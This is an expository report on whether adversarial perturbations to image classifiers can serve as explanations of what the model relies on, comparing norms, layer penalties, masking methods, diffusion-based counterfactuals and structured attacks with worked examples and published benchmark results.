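# Adversarial perturbations as explanations of what a model relies on

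## What an adversarial perturbation is, and what it could explain

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, found by optimisation, that makes the model give a different answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. A perturbation too faint for a person to see can change a classifier's answer from "whale" to "turtle". Security researchers study these perturbations because an attacker could use them. They also interest people who want to know how a model reaches its answers, because if changing certain pixels changes the answer, the model may have been using those pixels.

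Such evidence is needed in practice. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) describes a competition-winning classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark, which appeared on many of the horse photographs in the dataset. The test photographs came from the same dataset, so the classifier's accuracy did not reveal the problem, and neither the organisers nor the participants noticed it for years.

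Adversarial perturbations look well suited to exposing such cases because they fit the definition of a counterfactual explanation, which is a smallest change to the input that would have changed the outcome. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. An adversarial perturbation changes pixels instead of income. But the smallest change that stops a classifier from labelling a picture "bird" usually alters pixels all over the picture, in a pattern that resembles noise, rather than altering the bird itself. That pattern may reflect what the model uses, or it may mostly reflect how the researcher set up the search.

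### Scores, gradients and saliency maps

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A common input size is 224 × 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 150,528 numbers. The network uses these to compute one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses the standard terms "logits" for the raw scores and "softmax" for the function that converts them into positive numbers that add up to one. People treat these converted scores as probabilities.

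The gradient of a score gives, for each input number, how fast the score would change if that number rose slightly and the others stayed fixed. One backward pass through the network computes all 150,528 entries.

A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each pixel's importance to a model's answer. The simplest version uses the absolute value of the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, kept the largest of these values across the three colour channels at each pixel. They reasoned from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and a large weight marks an important pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the gradient supplies the weights. With the help of a colour-based segmentation step, the maps located objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge (a contest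 on labelled photographs) with an error of 46.4 per cent, although the network had learned from class labels alone. The winner of the challenge, whose method was not limited to class labels, had an error of 29.9 per cent.

Simonyan and colleagues described the bright pixels as those that need to change least to affect the score most, which is very close to the definition of an adversarial perturbation. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) goes further and equates pixels that have large gradients with pixels the network is "looking at". The inputs that fit one description can be entirely different from those that fit the other, even in a model with four inputs.

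### How the search works

Write x for the image and δ for the perturbation, so that the classifier receives x + δ. Researchers pose the search in one of two ways:

- Penalty form: minimise attack loss(x + δ) + λ × size(δ).
- Budget form: maximise loss(x + δ), subject to size(δ) ≤ ε.

In the penalty form, the attack loss falls as the model gets closer to a wrong answer. One common choice is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the class that the attacker wants. The constant λ sets the penalty for a large perturbation, and the attacker solves the problem repeatedly with different values of λ to find the smallest perturbation that works. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the budget form because they wanted to train models on perturbed inputs so that small perturbations would no longer change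 the answer. Their attacker maximizes the same loss that ordinary training minimizes.

The two forms are mathematically close. Elliott and colleagues note that a solution with a penalty on Euclidean length is also a solution within some limit on that length. In practice, the penalty form is used to find how small a change can flip the answer, while the budget form is used to find how much damage a change of a given size can do. The budget form's result tends to use the whole budget, even where a smaller change would have flipped the answer, so which form produced a perturbation matters to anyone who wants a counterfactual explanation.

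The standard method for the budget form is gradient ascent with projection. For a limit on the largest single change, it runs as follows:

1. Start from the image, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input number.
3. Move every number by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss: up where the gradient is positive, down where it is negative.
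4. Project the result. Wherever a number has moved further than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising.

For a limit on Euclidean length, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation until it fits.

Mądry and colleagues ran this search on small networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and tiny photographs (CIFAR-10). The loss levelled off after a few steps, and when they restarted from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly. But the perturbations were about as far apart as random points, at angles close to 90 degrees. This is a problem for treating one perturbation as *the* explanation of an answer, since another run would have produced a very different one with the same effect. The runs may still have had something in common, because with so many input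 numbers, a faint shared component can cause much of the effect while barely changing the angle.

Attacks can also be targeted, where the perturbation must produce one chosen wrong class, or untargeted, where any wrong class counts. The choice affects what the perturbation could explain. A targeted perturbation that changes the answer from "whale" to "turtle" may remove evidence for a whale, add evidence for a turtle, or do both, and the new answer does not show how much of each it did.

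Most perturbations fit a single image. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes the answer for most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns from 10,000 training images. Whenever the current pattern failed on an image, they added the smallest extra change that would carry that image across the boundary between classes, and then projected the sum back within the limit. With no value allowed to move by more than 10, in images whose largest value was typically about 250, the patterns changed the answers of six ImageNet networks of the time on 78 to 94 per cent of new images. A pattern that exists before anyone has picked the image cannot depend on what the image contains. It may expose something about the model in general, but it cannot explain why the model gave this particular photograph its label.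 (Adversarial patches, which visibly replace a small area of the picture, are usually universal in this sense too.)

### One model, four perturbations

A norm measures a perturbation's size. Four are common: the largest single change (L-infinity), the Euclidean length (L2), the sum of the absolute changes (L1) and the number of changed pixels (L0). *Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) adds a group penalty, which divides the input into blocks and sums the Euclidean length of each block's changes over all blocks.

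A linear model small enough to solve by hand shows the effect of these choices. Its score is the weighted sum of four inputs, with weights 4, 2, 2 and 1. The inputs are standardised, so zero means average and a negative value means below average. The present score is 5 and the answer changes when it reaches zero, so the perturbation must lower the score by 5. For the group penalty, inputs 1 and 2 form one block and inputs 3 and 4 the other. Each row of the table gives the smallest perturbation under one measure, followed by its size under all four measures.

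| Measure kept small | Change to inputs 1 to 4 | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Group penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | −5/9, −5/9, −5/9, −5/9 | 0.56 | 1.11 | 2.22 | 1.57 |
| L2 | −0.8, −0.4, −0.4, −0.2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.34 |
| L1 | −1.25, 0, 0, 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Group penalty | −1.0, −0.5, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.50 | 1.12 |

Under L-infinity only the largest change counts, so once one input has moved, moving the others by the same amount does not make the perturbation larger. The smallest perturbation therefore moves all four inputs equally, and since the weights add up to 9, each must fall by 5/9. Under L2, large changes count disproportionately, and the smallest perturbation changes each input in proportion to its weight. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the general formula, which is the weights multiplied by minus the score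 and divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is −5/25 times (4, 2, 2, 1).

L1 penalizes every unit of change equally, whichever input it falls on. The whole change therefore goes to the input where a unit has the most effect, which here is the first, and lowers it by 5/4 = 1.25. Even if the second weight were 3.9, only the first input would change. The group penalty uses the same rule to select a block and the L2 rule to distribute the change within it. L0 does not distinguish between lowering the first input by 1.25 and lowering the fourth by 5, since each changes one input, so an L0 attack needs a further limit to determine which to use.

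The model is the same in every row, but someone who saw only the L1 row might conclude that it depends on a single input, and someone who saw only the L-infinity row might conclude that it depends on all four equally. The same applies to images. An L-infinity or L2 search should be expected to return a diffuse perturbation, which changes nearly every pixel a little, while a localised perturbation, confined to a few connected regions, may be compact because of the penalty. Each norm still preserves some facts about the model, though it loses others. The L2 row reproduces the ratios of the weights exactly, and the L1 row correctly identifies the largest weight.

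### Sensitivity and reliance

The table does not include the input because any input with a score of 5 gives the same four rows. Suppose the input is (0, 1.5, 1, 0). Input 2 contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 and input 3 contributes 2 × 1 = 2, which together make up the whole score. Yet the L1 attack changes only input 1, from 0 to −1.25. It overturns the answer by adding evidence against it, without removing the evidence that produced it.

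Sensitivity is how much the output would change if a given part of the input changed. Reliance is how much the current output depends on the current value of that part. In this model, the sensitivities are (4, 2, 2, 1) and the reliances are (0, 3, 2, 0). The input (1.25, 0, 0, 0) also scores 5 and has the same sensitivities, but its reliances are (5, 0, 0, 0). A gradient saliency map or a smallest perturbation would be identical for the two inputs, even though the model relies on entirely different parts of each.

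This distinction is well established in research on saliency maps. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate local methods, which describe the effect of tiny changes to the current input, from global methods, which describe a feature's effect compared with a baseline. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) makes the same distinction for language models, but uses "saliency" for what this report calls reliance. Samek and Müller write that sensitivity analysis explains the change in a prediction rather than the prediction itself.

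Multiplying each weight by its input, as above, is the usual way to calculate reliance in a linear model. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that any method that meets three common requirements must give this result when the model is linear. But the calculation still needs a reference point, and the figures above use zero, the average of each input. If we use −1 instead, the contributions of the input (0, 1.5, 1, 0) become 4, 5, 4 and 1. Input 1 now matters because its average value raises the output compared with a low value. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the field and conclude that no method for scoring features is free of such assumptions. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Reliance is therefore the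 quantity most people want, but it has no single value because it depends on the method and the reference point.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) shows that no single saliency map can satisfy both notions of importance, even for linear models. For example, a linear model with four inputs has five parameters (four weights and a constant), but its saliency map has only four entries.

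A search guided by the gradient can also miss an input that the model relies on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function of one input whose output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, so the search would find nothing to change, even though that input is the only reason the output is 1.

Unlike the four-weight model, a deep network has gradients that vary from image to image, so a perturbation can carry some information about the specific image. Experiments have to determine how much.

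### Why many tiny changes add up

The four-weight model needs visible changes of about half a unit, but an image classifier can fail after changes that nobody can see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple reason. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have an average magnitude of m, moving every input by ε in the direction that raises the score will raise it by ε × m × n. In the four-weight model, that is 5/9 × 2.25 × 4 = 5. The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

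GoogLeNet, an image network from 2014, takes 150,528 input values per image. Goodfellow and colleagues changed its answer with an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. In a linear model with as many inputs, an adversarial perturbation of that size would move the score by 5 even if the weights averaged only about 0.005 in magnitude, because every part of it pushes the score in the same direction. Random noise of the same strength would do almost nothing, because its effects largely cancel. If all the weights have equal magnitude, the adversarial perturbation is about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as effective as typical random noise, though it may also look random to a person.

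A second experiment in the same paper is more relevant to explanation, because it shows that an accurate description of a model can be useless to the person looking at it. The researchers trained a linear classifier to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. For such a model, the most damaging L-infinity perturbation is known exactly and consists of the signs of the weights. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.25, it raised the error rate to 99 per cent. The perturbation gives the direction in which every pixel pushes the score, but Goodfellow and colleagues report that a human observer would not readily connect it with 3s and 7s.

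Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, directly tested whether the argument carries over to deep networks. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they behave as a single linear model within each of many small regions. If the linear account held literally, an image and its perturbed copy would be in the same region. They found that the line between the two crosses many regions, typically more than a line of equal length in a random direction. The gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the image by more than 250 per cent on average. They concluded that the core assumption of the linear account is false.

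That result rules out the strict version, in which one could predict the new score from the gradient at the image. A weaker version is still possible, because many small changes can add up as long as most of them move the score in the intended direction. Attacks that take a single step along the signs of the gradient do succeed, and in experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, one such step fooled a deep digit classifier on 89.4 per cent of test images. The result also affects how one interprets an L2 perturbation. On a single linear region, the perturbation would be a scaled copy of the gradient, so a researcher would learn nothing from it that a saliency map does not show. Across many regions, it is at best a rough average of gradients.

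Elliott and colleagues point to another mechanism, known as exploding gradients. A network multiplies its signals at each layer, so a small change in certain directions can grow exponentially with depth. This would explain attacks that alter only a few pixels, where there are few small changes to add up. Both mechanisms can operate in the same network, and both imply that a perturbation might succeed without changing anything a person would call evidence.

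### What the experiments have to settle

Reading a perturbation as an explanation involves three claims, and each can be true while the others are false.

1. The perturbation falls on the parts of the input that the model relies on. The four-weight model gives reason for doubt, since the norm alone can move the change from one input to all of them. Researchers can test the claim by altering the penalty, or by planting a known cause in a model and checking whether the perturbation finds it.
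2. The pattern inside the perturbation is a feature that the model has learned from its data. The alternative is that it is a by-product of how the network stores and combines its features, with no counterpart in the world.
3. A person who studies the perturbation can draw a correct conclusion from it, such as a prediction about which other images will fool the model. The digits experiment shows that this does not follow from the accuracy of the perturbation, so it needs tests of its own, on new images and with human observers.

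## A penalty that moves diffuse noise onto the object

The smallest edit that removes the label "bird" rarely falls on the bird. To find out why, Elliott and colleagues changed the search so that the edits, while still invisible, are concentrated on the object and leave most of the background unchanged. Whether these edits are explanations depends partly on what counts as a counterfactual explanation and partly on how much the usual tests of heatmaps can detect.

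### Counterfactuals and attacks

The proposal to explain automated decisions through counterfactuals comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. (Russell later worked on the bird question too.) Their search minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the model, y′ the output the person wanted and d the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′. If x is an image, this is the penalty form of an adversarial attack. They said so themselves, calling the adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name".

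Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why the results on images are so unhelpful. Attack researchers choose distances that favour small changes to many variables, and the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. Both problems also appeared in a small model that they trained to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs: earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race. They searched for changes to the inputs that would produce an average prediction. With Euclidean distance, the search returned values such as 0.9 and −0.3 for race, which the dataset codes only as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search proposed grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. They then switched to the sum of absolute changes, with each input scaled by its typical spread. The grade averages no longer changed, and the answers became readable. For example, one student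 would have needed an exam score of 34 instead of 39.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that the two searches are formally equivalent but reject both reasons. Some attacks change only one visible pixel, the sparsest possible change, yet explain nothing. Others still work after the image is printed and photographed with a cheap camera, so such images can hardly be called impossible. Browne and Swift argue that the difference lies in what the inputs mean. An applicant knows what income is, but the redness of one pixel means nothing to anyone. They suggest that a usable counterfactual for an image would have to refer to internal units that respond to something recognisable, such as hubcaps.

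Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes the two by definition. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. With a digit classifier that never errs, one could still search for the smallest change that turns its answer from 3 to 9, but the result would be a genuine 9, so the classifier has counterfactuals and no adversarial examples. Freiesleben adds a lesser difference, which is that a counterfactual has to be as close to the original as possible, whereas an attack only has to be close enough.

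By Freiesleben's definitions, one image can be both a counterfactual explanation and an adversarial example. After an invisible edit, the picture still shows a bird, so the new label is wrong and the edited image is an adversarial example, wherever the changes fall. The statement "with these changes, the model would have answered differently" is still true, but its usefulness is disputed. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out conditions under which common methods for generating the two are equivalent. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) still excludes adversarial examples as implausible images.

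At the other extreme, Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *FIMAP*, read the smallest perturbation as a list of important inputs. They argue that any input that makes up a large share of the perturbation must have contributed substantially to the answer. The four-weight model is a counterexample, since its L1 and L2 perturbations change input 1 the most even when that input contributed nothing to the score.

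### Making amplified changes expensive

Elliott and colleagues started from exploding gradients, in which some small changes grow rapidly from layer to layer. A search for the smallest change to the input will favour the directions that the network amplifies most, whatever they correspond to in the picture. They argued that these directions also lead away from natural images, because a well-trained classifier should respond smoothly to natural images. Restricting the search to natural images would have been ideal, but nobody could then model that set well enough for ordinary photographs, so they penalised the amplification instead.

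Their loss has three terms:

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ × Σ ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖² + λ × ‖x′ − x‖²

M is the margin, the score of the original class minus the highest score among the others. The label changes once M falls to zero. The ImageNet tests used a target T of −2, so the search aims somewhat past the boundary. The last term is the usual penalty on Euclidean length. The middle term is new. It is a sum over a chosen set of layers, where C_l(x) is the output of layer l. Image researchers call this quantity a perceptual loss and use it to compare pictures by a network's responses to them. The weights were λ = 1 and λ′ = 10,000.

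This loss does not refer to location, which counts in its favour, since the perturbation could have gathered anywhere. But the new term amounts to a new norm. For small changes, the layers respond almost linearly, so the term penalises each direction more the more the penalised layers amplify it. Suppose that in the four-weight model it penalises a squared change to input 1 16 times as much as one to any other input, because an intermediate layer amplifies input 1. The smallest perturbation under this norm is then (−0.125, −1, −1, −0.5) instead of (−0.8, −0.4, −0.4, −0.2), so the input with the largest weight now changes least. A penalised perturbation therefore reflects both how sensitive the final score is to each input and how strongly the intermediate layers respond to it.

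The choice of layers also matters. Elliott and colleagues tried every range of consecutive layers in VGG19, an image network from 2014, and measured how often the heatmap failed to locate the object. The error rate was 0.425 with a penalty on a block of middle layers, 0.526 with a penalty on only the first layer, and 0.574 with a penalty on only the last layer they tried. With no layer penalty, the same thresholding rule gave about 0.50 on a larger set of images, so a badly placed penalty may be worse than none.

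To turn a perturbation into a heatmap, they squared the change in each colour channel, averaged the three squares at each pixel and blurred the result with a Gaussian filter of width σ. The heatmap shows where and how strongly the image changed, but not the pattern of the change, including whether a pixel became lighter or darker.

### The scores

Elliott and colleagues compared perturbations with and without the layer penalty on three standard kinds of test.

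- **Localisation.** Keep only the heatmap values above a threshold, take the largest connected region and draw a box around it. The box counts as correct if its overlap with the box that people drew around the object is at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together. The score is the share of failures.
- **Deletion and insertion.** For deletion, turn pixels grey in order of importance and record how the classifier's confidence in the class falls. For insertion, start from a blurred copy and restore the pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the resulting curve, so a good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.
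- **The pointing game.** Take the single highest point of the heatmap and check whether it lies on an object of the named class.

The table includes Grad-CAM, a widely used method that builds a coarse heatmap from the activations of a late layer.

| Test | No layer penalty | Layer penalty | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error, 2,000 ImageNet images | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Deletion, no blur (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
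| Insertion, no blur (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Pointing game, all images | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.6% |
| Pointing game, difficult images | 62.9% | 69.0% | 74.0% |

Another variant, which multiplies the perturbation by the gradient of the class score, reduced the localisation error to 0.41, the lowest of any method compared. In the difficult pointing images, the object fills less than a quarter of the picture and something of another class also appears. Always choosing the centre of the image scored 69.6 per cent on the full set and 42.4 per cent on the difficult one.

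The penalty helped on every test. The drop from 0.46 to 0.43 corresponds to about 60 of the 2,000 images, and Elliott and colleagues chose the layers using the first 1,000 images, which appear to be half of the same set. The gain in insertion is much larger. The results on the difficult pointing images are also good evidence that the penalty helps, because guessing the centre does badly on those images.

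The methods rank differently on different tests. *Extremal perturbations*, the method of *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), looks for the smooth mask of a fixed area that most affects the output. It came first in the pointing game on images of the original size, with 88.0 per cent, and last in localisation, with an error of 0.52. The pointing game requires a single point, while localisation requires the object's full extent.

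Elliott and colleagues also checked whether the heatmaps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with untrained ones, starting at the final layer and working backwards. The heatmap spread from the object to other objects and to textured areas, and by the later stages it had mostly disappeared. A method that only detected edges would have produced the same heatmap throughout. However, they judged the result by eye on three images. A heatmap can also depend on the trained weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

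### What the blurring does

Even without the layer penalty, ordinary L2 perturbations, which look like noise spread over the whole picture, had a lower localisation error than Grad-CAM. They also beat the centre guess in the pointing game by almost 12 percentage points.

Much of this comes from the processing. Squaring exaggerates differences, so a pixel that changes twice as much as its neighbour becomes four times as bright. Gaussian blurring then averages over the equivalent of about 5,000 pixels, or a tenth of a 224 × 224 image, at σ = 20, where the localisation results stopped improving. If neighbouring pixels varied independently, this would shrink the random variation by a factor of about 70. A region where the changes are only slightly stronger on average would then stand out, and the threshold would remove the rest.

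So the diffuse perturbation carries some information about where the object is, but the heatmap exaggerates how concentrated the change is. A reader who sees a bright blob over a bird cannot tell that most of the change may lie elsewhere.

In the insertion test, a blur of σ = 2.5 without the layer penalty raised the score from 0.42 to 0.54, as much as the penalty did without blur. The same blur worsened the deletion score from 0.10 to 0.15. In the pointing game, the best blur was wider, with σ = 62 for the unpenalised perturbations and 48 for the penalised ones. Elliott and colleagues note that wide blurs favour the centre of the picture, because their filter treats everything beyond the edge as zero. The penalty looked better when they capped σ at 25, since the unpenalised score fell from 81.2 to 78.8 per cent while the penalised score fell only from 85.1 to 84.8.

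One of their baselines ignores the classifier and scores each pixel by how much it differs from a blurred copy of the image, which picks out fine detail. It reached 0.14 on deletion and 0.59 on insertion, better on both than the plain gradient (0.19 and 0.51) and the blurred, unpenalised perturbation (0.15 and 0.54). A heatmap with no information about a model can therefore score better than one computed from it, so only results well beyond this baseline give much information about the classifier. The penalised perturbation with a blur of 2.5 is a moderate improvement on the baseline, at 0.11 and 0.62.

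### When the object is the wrong answer

Localisation and pointing tests count an explanation as good if it falls on the object that people have marked. For the horse classifier that relied on a copyright watermark, both tests would therefore fail a heatmap that correctly marked the watermark and pass one that wrongly marked the horse.

Elliott and colleagues show three of their own failures. For a tricycle the heatmap marks the children beside it, for a rain barrel it marks the pipes, and for an alp it marks people in front of the mountain. They also mention a lawnmower whose heatmap includes the legs of the person behind it. They attribute some of these errors to "supporting classes adjacent to the object". But if photographs of tricycles usually include children, a classifier could well have learned to use the children as evidence, and the test would then count an accurate heatmap as an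 error.

Shoshan and Ratner (2018), in *Regularized adversarial examples for model interpretability*, make this argument about a classifier that looks for malignant lesions in mammograms. If the model is flawed, its explanation should reveal the flaw. Tissue outside the marked lesion may also be legitimate evidence. They still reported overlap with the lesions, partly to check that their perturbations were not fooling the model in nonsensical ways.

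A direct experiment can often settle such a case. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) searched for the smallest region that, when blurred, makes the classifier stop predicting the class. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", this region was on a spoon, not the jar of sauce. They then blurred each by hand, and blurring the spoon lowered the class score more than blurring the jar. ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce appeared to contain more spoons than jars. Covering the children next to the tricycle would be the same kind of test.

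Even when a classifier doesn't rely on spurious cues, accurate explanations of it can score poorly on localisation and pointing tests. In an image of a Pekinese, Fong and Vedaldi's method marked only the face, and it rated eyes as more important than feet in each of 76 animal classes. If the classifier needs only the face to recognise a dog, an accurate heatmap will cover the face, and a box around the face may not overlap enough with a box around the whole dog. Fong and Vedaldi therefore did not expect their method to do well on localisation or pointing. On COCO, a dataset of cluttered scenes, it pointed correctly in 37.5 per cent of cases, against 51.0 per cent for the best method they compared.

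In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) prefer the deletion test as a measure of faithfulness to the model because deletion, like insertion, needs no human labels. The baseline without a classifier shows that this test has weaknesses too. Good heatmaps also don't necessarily help people. Fel (2024) reports in *Sparks of Explainability* that heatmaps were enough for real users to spot biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones.

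Even when a heatmap succeeds and the perturbation falls on the bird, it is not evidence that the classifier ignores the sky. Wachter and colleagues made a similar point about counterfactuals in the study of law students. A counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the prediction depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race is irrelevant.

### Masks that add evidence

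The search for Fong and Vedaldi's masks was, in their words, "strongly attracted" by artefacts, even though a mask can only fade parts of the image towards a blur, a flat colour or noise. That limit makes masks look safer than free perturbations, because they seem able to remove evidence but not to create any. In one picture the search produced faint swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it produced sharp marks in the sky instead of deleting a pole. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, found a mask that stopped the classifier from recognising a tabby cat but was so faint that people could hardly see its effect.

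Dabkowski and Gal explain that removing part of an image always means putting something else in its place. Painting part of a picture green may add evidence for grass, and with it for animals that often appear on grass. An optimiser that controls every pixel of the mask can exploit this by building an adversarial pattern out of tiny deletions. In the deletion test, scattered grey pixels may likewise disturb the classifier in ways that have little to do with the evidence they covered. This could partly explain why unblurred heatmaps score better on that test.

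Fong and Vedaldi prevented fine patterns by optimising a mask of only 28 × 28 values and enlarging it eightfold. They also penalised abrupt changes in the mask and shifted it at random by a few pixels during the search. The masks became smooth and compact, but partly because the method could not produce any other kind. It also failed to produce clear heatmaps for very small objects, a failure they attribute to the penalties.

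Wagner and colleagues wanted explanations at the level of single pixels, so they constrained the network's responses instead of the mask. In their method, a neuron may respond to the masked image only if it also responded to the original, and no more strongly. The search enforces this by discarding any part of the gradient that would push a neuron past that limit. If neurons represent features at particular places, the masked image cannot contain a feature that was absent from the original.

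They tested the defence with a search that should fail. It started from a grey image and revealed parts of a photograph until the classifier reported a class that was not in the photograph. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the target was the class that the classifier considered least likely. Without the defence, the search succeeded every time on all four networks. From a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, it produced an image that VGG16 labelled "limousine" with a probability of 1. With the defence, it succeeded on 0.2 per cent of images for VGG16 and on none for the other three networks. An unconstrained search over masks can therefore find "evidence" for almost any answer, so a mask that changes the answer is weak support for a claim about what the model normally uses.

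The layer penalty in Elliott and colleagues' loss is similar to this defence but less strict. It penalises every change in the chosen layers, but still allows new activity if the effect on the label outweighs the penalty. Their margin also falls whenever a rival class gains, so a penalised perturbation can still change "bird" to something else by adding evidence for the rival. Wagner and colleagues' version can only weaken existing activity, so it comes closer to measuring what the model relies on.

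The explanations for school buses kept the yellow, while those for minivans consisted mainly of edges, which suggested that the model relied more on colour for school buses. The researchers confirmed this independently by swapping the colour channels of correctly classified images. The predicted label stayed the same in 83.3 per cent of cases for 21 minivans and in 8.3 per cent for 42 school buses.

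### Realistic edits within a chosen region

Image generators have since removed the obstacle that led Elliott and colleagues to their penalty. A diffusion model, which produces pictures by gradually removing noise, can keep the altered image realistic while the classifier steers it towards another label. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) justifies this approach on the usual grounds that attacks on undefended models tend to produce imperceptible noise rather than meaningful changes.

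Realistic edits were still hard to interpret. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of a jay that a recent method had edited until the classifier labeled it a bulbul, another bird. The result looks natural, but the method had changed the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. Any of these changes might have caused the new label, and a viewer is likely to credit whichever one they already thought mattered.

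Their solution is to fix a region in advance and let the generator repaint only that region. Everything outside it stays identical, so the change inside it must have caused the new answer. A user can draw the region by hand, or the method can select it from a saliency map. The method adds up the map's scores within squares of, for example, 16 × 16 pixels and keeps the highest-scoring squares up to a set share of the image, such as 5 per cent. On ImageNet, the edits scored up to four times better than earlier methods on a standard measure of realism.

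Sobieski and colleagues say that one can then state with certainty which part the new prediction is based on. This is right about the edited image, but we learn less about the original. In their example, repainting only the head changes the prediction from "jay" to "bulbul", and so does repainting only the body. Each edit shows that changing that region is sufficient, but not which region the classifier relied on when it predicted "jay". The generator may have succeeded by painting in strong evidence for a bulbul.

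The location of the edit is also no longer a result of the search, since the user or the saliency map supplies it. Newer methods let the region adapt during the search. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to guide two masks that confine the edit, and *CLEAR* (2026) concentrates changes in regions relevant to the target class while preserving the rest. A mask guided by gradients can miss part of the image that the classifier relies on, as can any gradient-guided search.

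## Attacks that must change pixels in groups

The layer penalty of Elliott and colleagues moved perturbations onto the object without restricting which pixels could change together. A separate line of research adds a penalty for each group of neighbouring pixels that the search changes (group sparsity), so the perturbation shrinks to a few connected regions. The results look much more like explanations than diffuse noise does, and the developers of these attacks often call them explainable. But the penalty makes perturbations compact for any model, so only the position of the regions can be evidence about a particular one.

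### From single pixels to blocks

The most direct way to concentrate a perturbation is to minimise the number of changed values (L0). Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so attacks approximate it. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025) replace the count with a smooth function that is near 0 for an unchanged value and near 1 for a clearly changed one. After each step, they reset the smallest changes to zero. In their example, changing 52 values makes the model classify a frog as a chameleon, down from 1,381 at an earlier stage of the same search. They suggest that such attacks can identify which characteristics a model's decision is most sensitive to. But the changed values can lie anywhere in the picture, and isolated dots rarely correspond to anything a person could name.

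Xu and colleagues describe L2 attacks, which change every pixel slightly, and single-pixel attacks, which change very few pixels drastically, as opposite extremes. Their StrAttack (2018) is a compromise. It slides a square mask across the image and groups the pixels under each position of the mask. It then searches for a perturbation that minimises the sum of the attack loss, the group penalty from the four-weight model, and a penalty on the perturbation's squared Euclidean length. The groups overlap if the mask moves by less than its own width. For ImageNet, Xu and colleagues placed blocks of 13 × 13 pixels edge to edge, which gives 529 blocks in a 299 × 299 image.

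After each step towards the target class, the group penalty reduces the length of the change in each block by a fixed amount. If the length is smaller than that amount, the whole block returns to its original values. A block therefore keeps its change only if its pixels together have enough effect on the model's answer. A last stage removes the smallest remaining changes, then optimises again without the group penalty, changing only the pixels that are left.

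Xu and colleagues compared StrAttack with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on 100 ImageNet images, with nine random target classes for each. Both attacks always succeeded. On average, the L2 attack changed 98 per cent of an image's 268,203 values, while StrAttack changed about 20 per cent. But StrAttack's perturbations had a larger L2 norm (1.06 against 0.68), and their largest single change was two and a half times as big.

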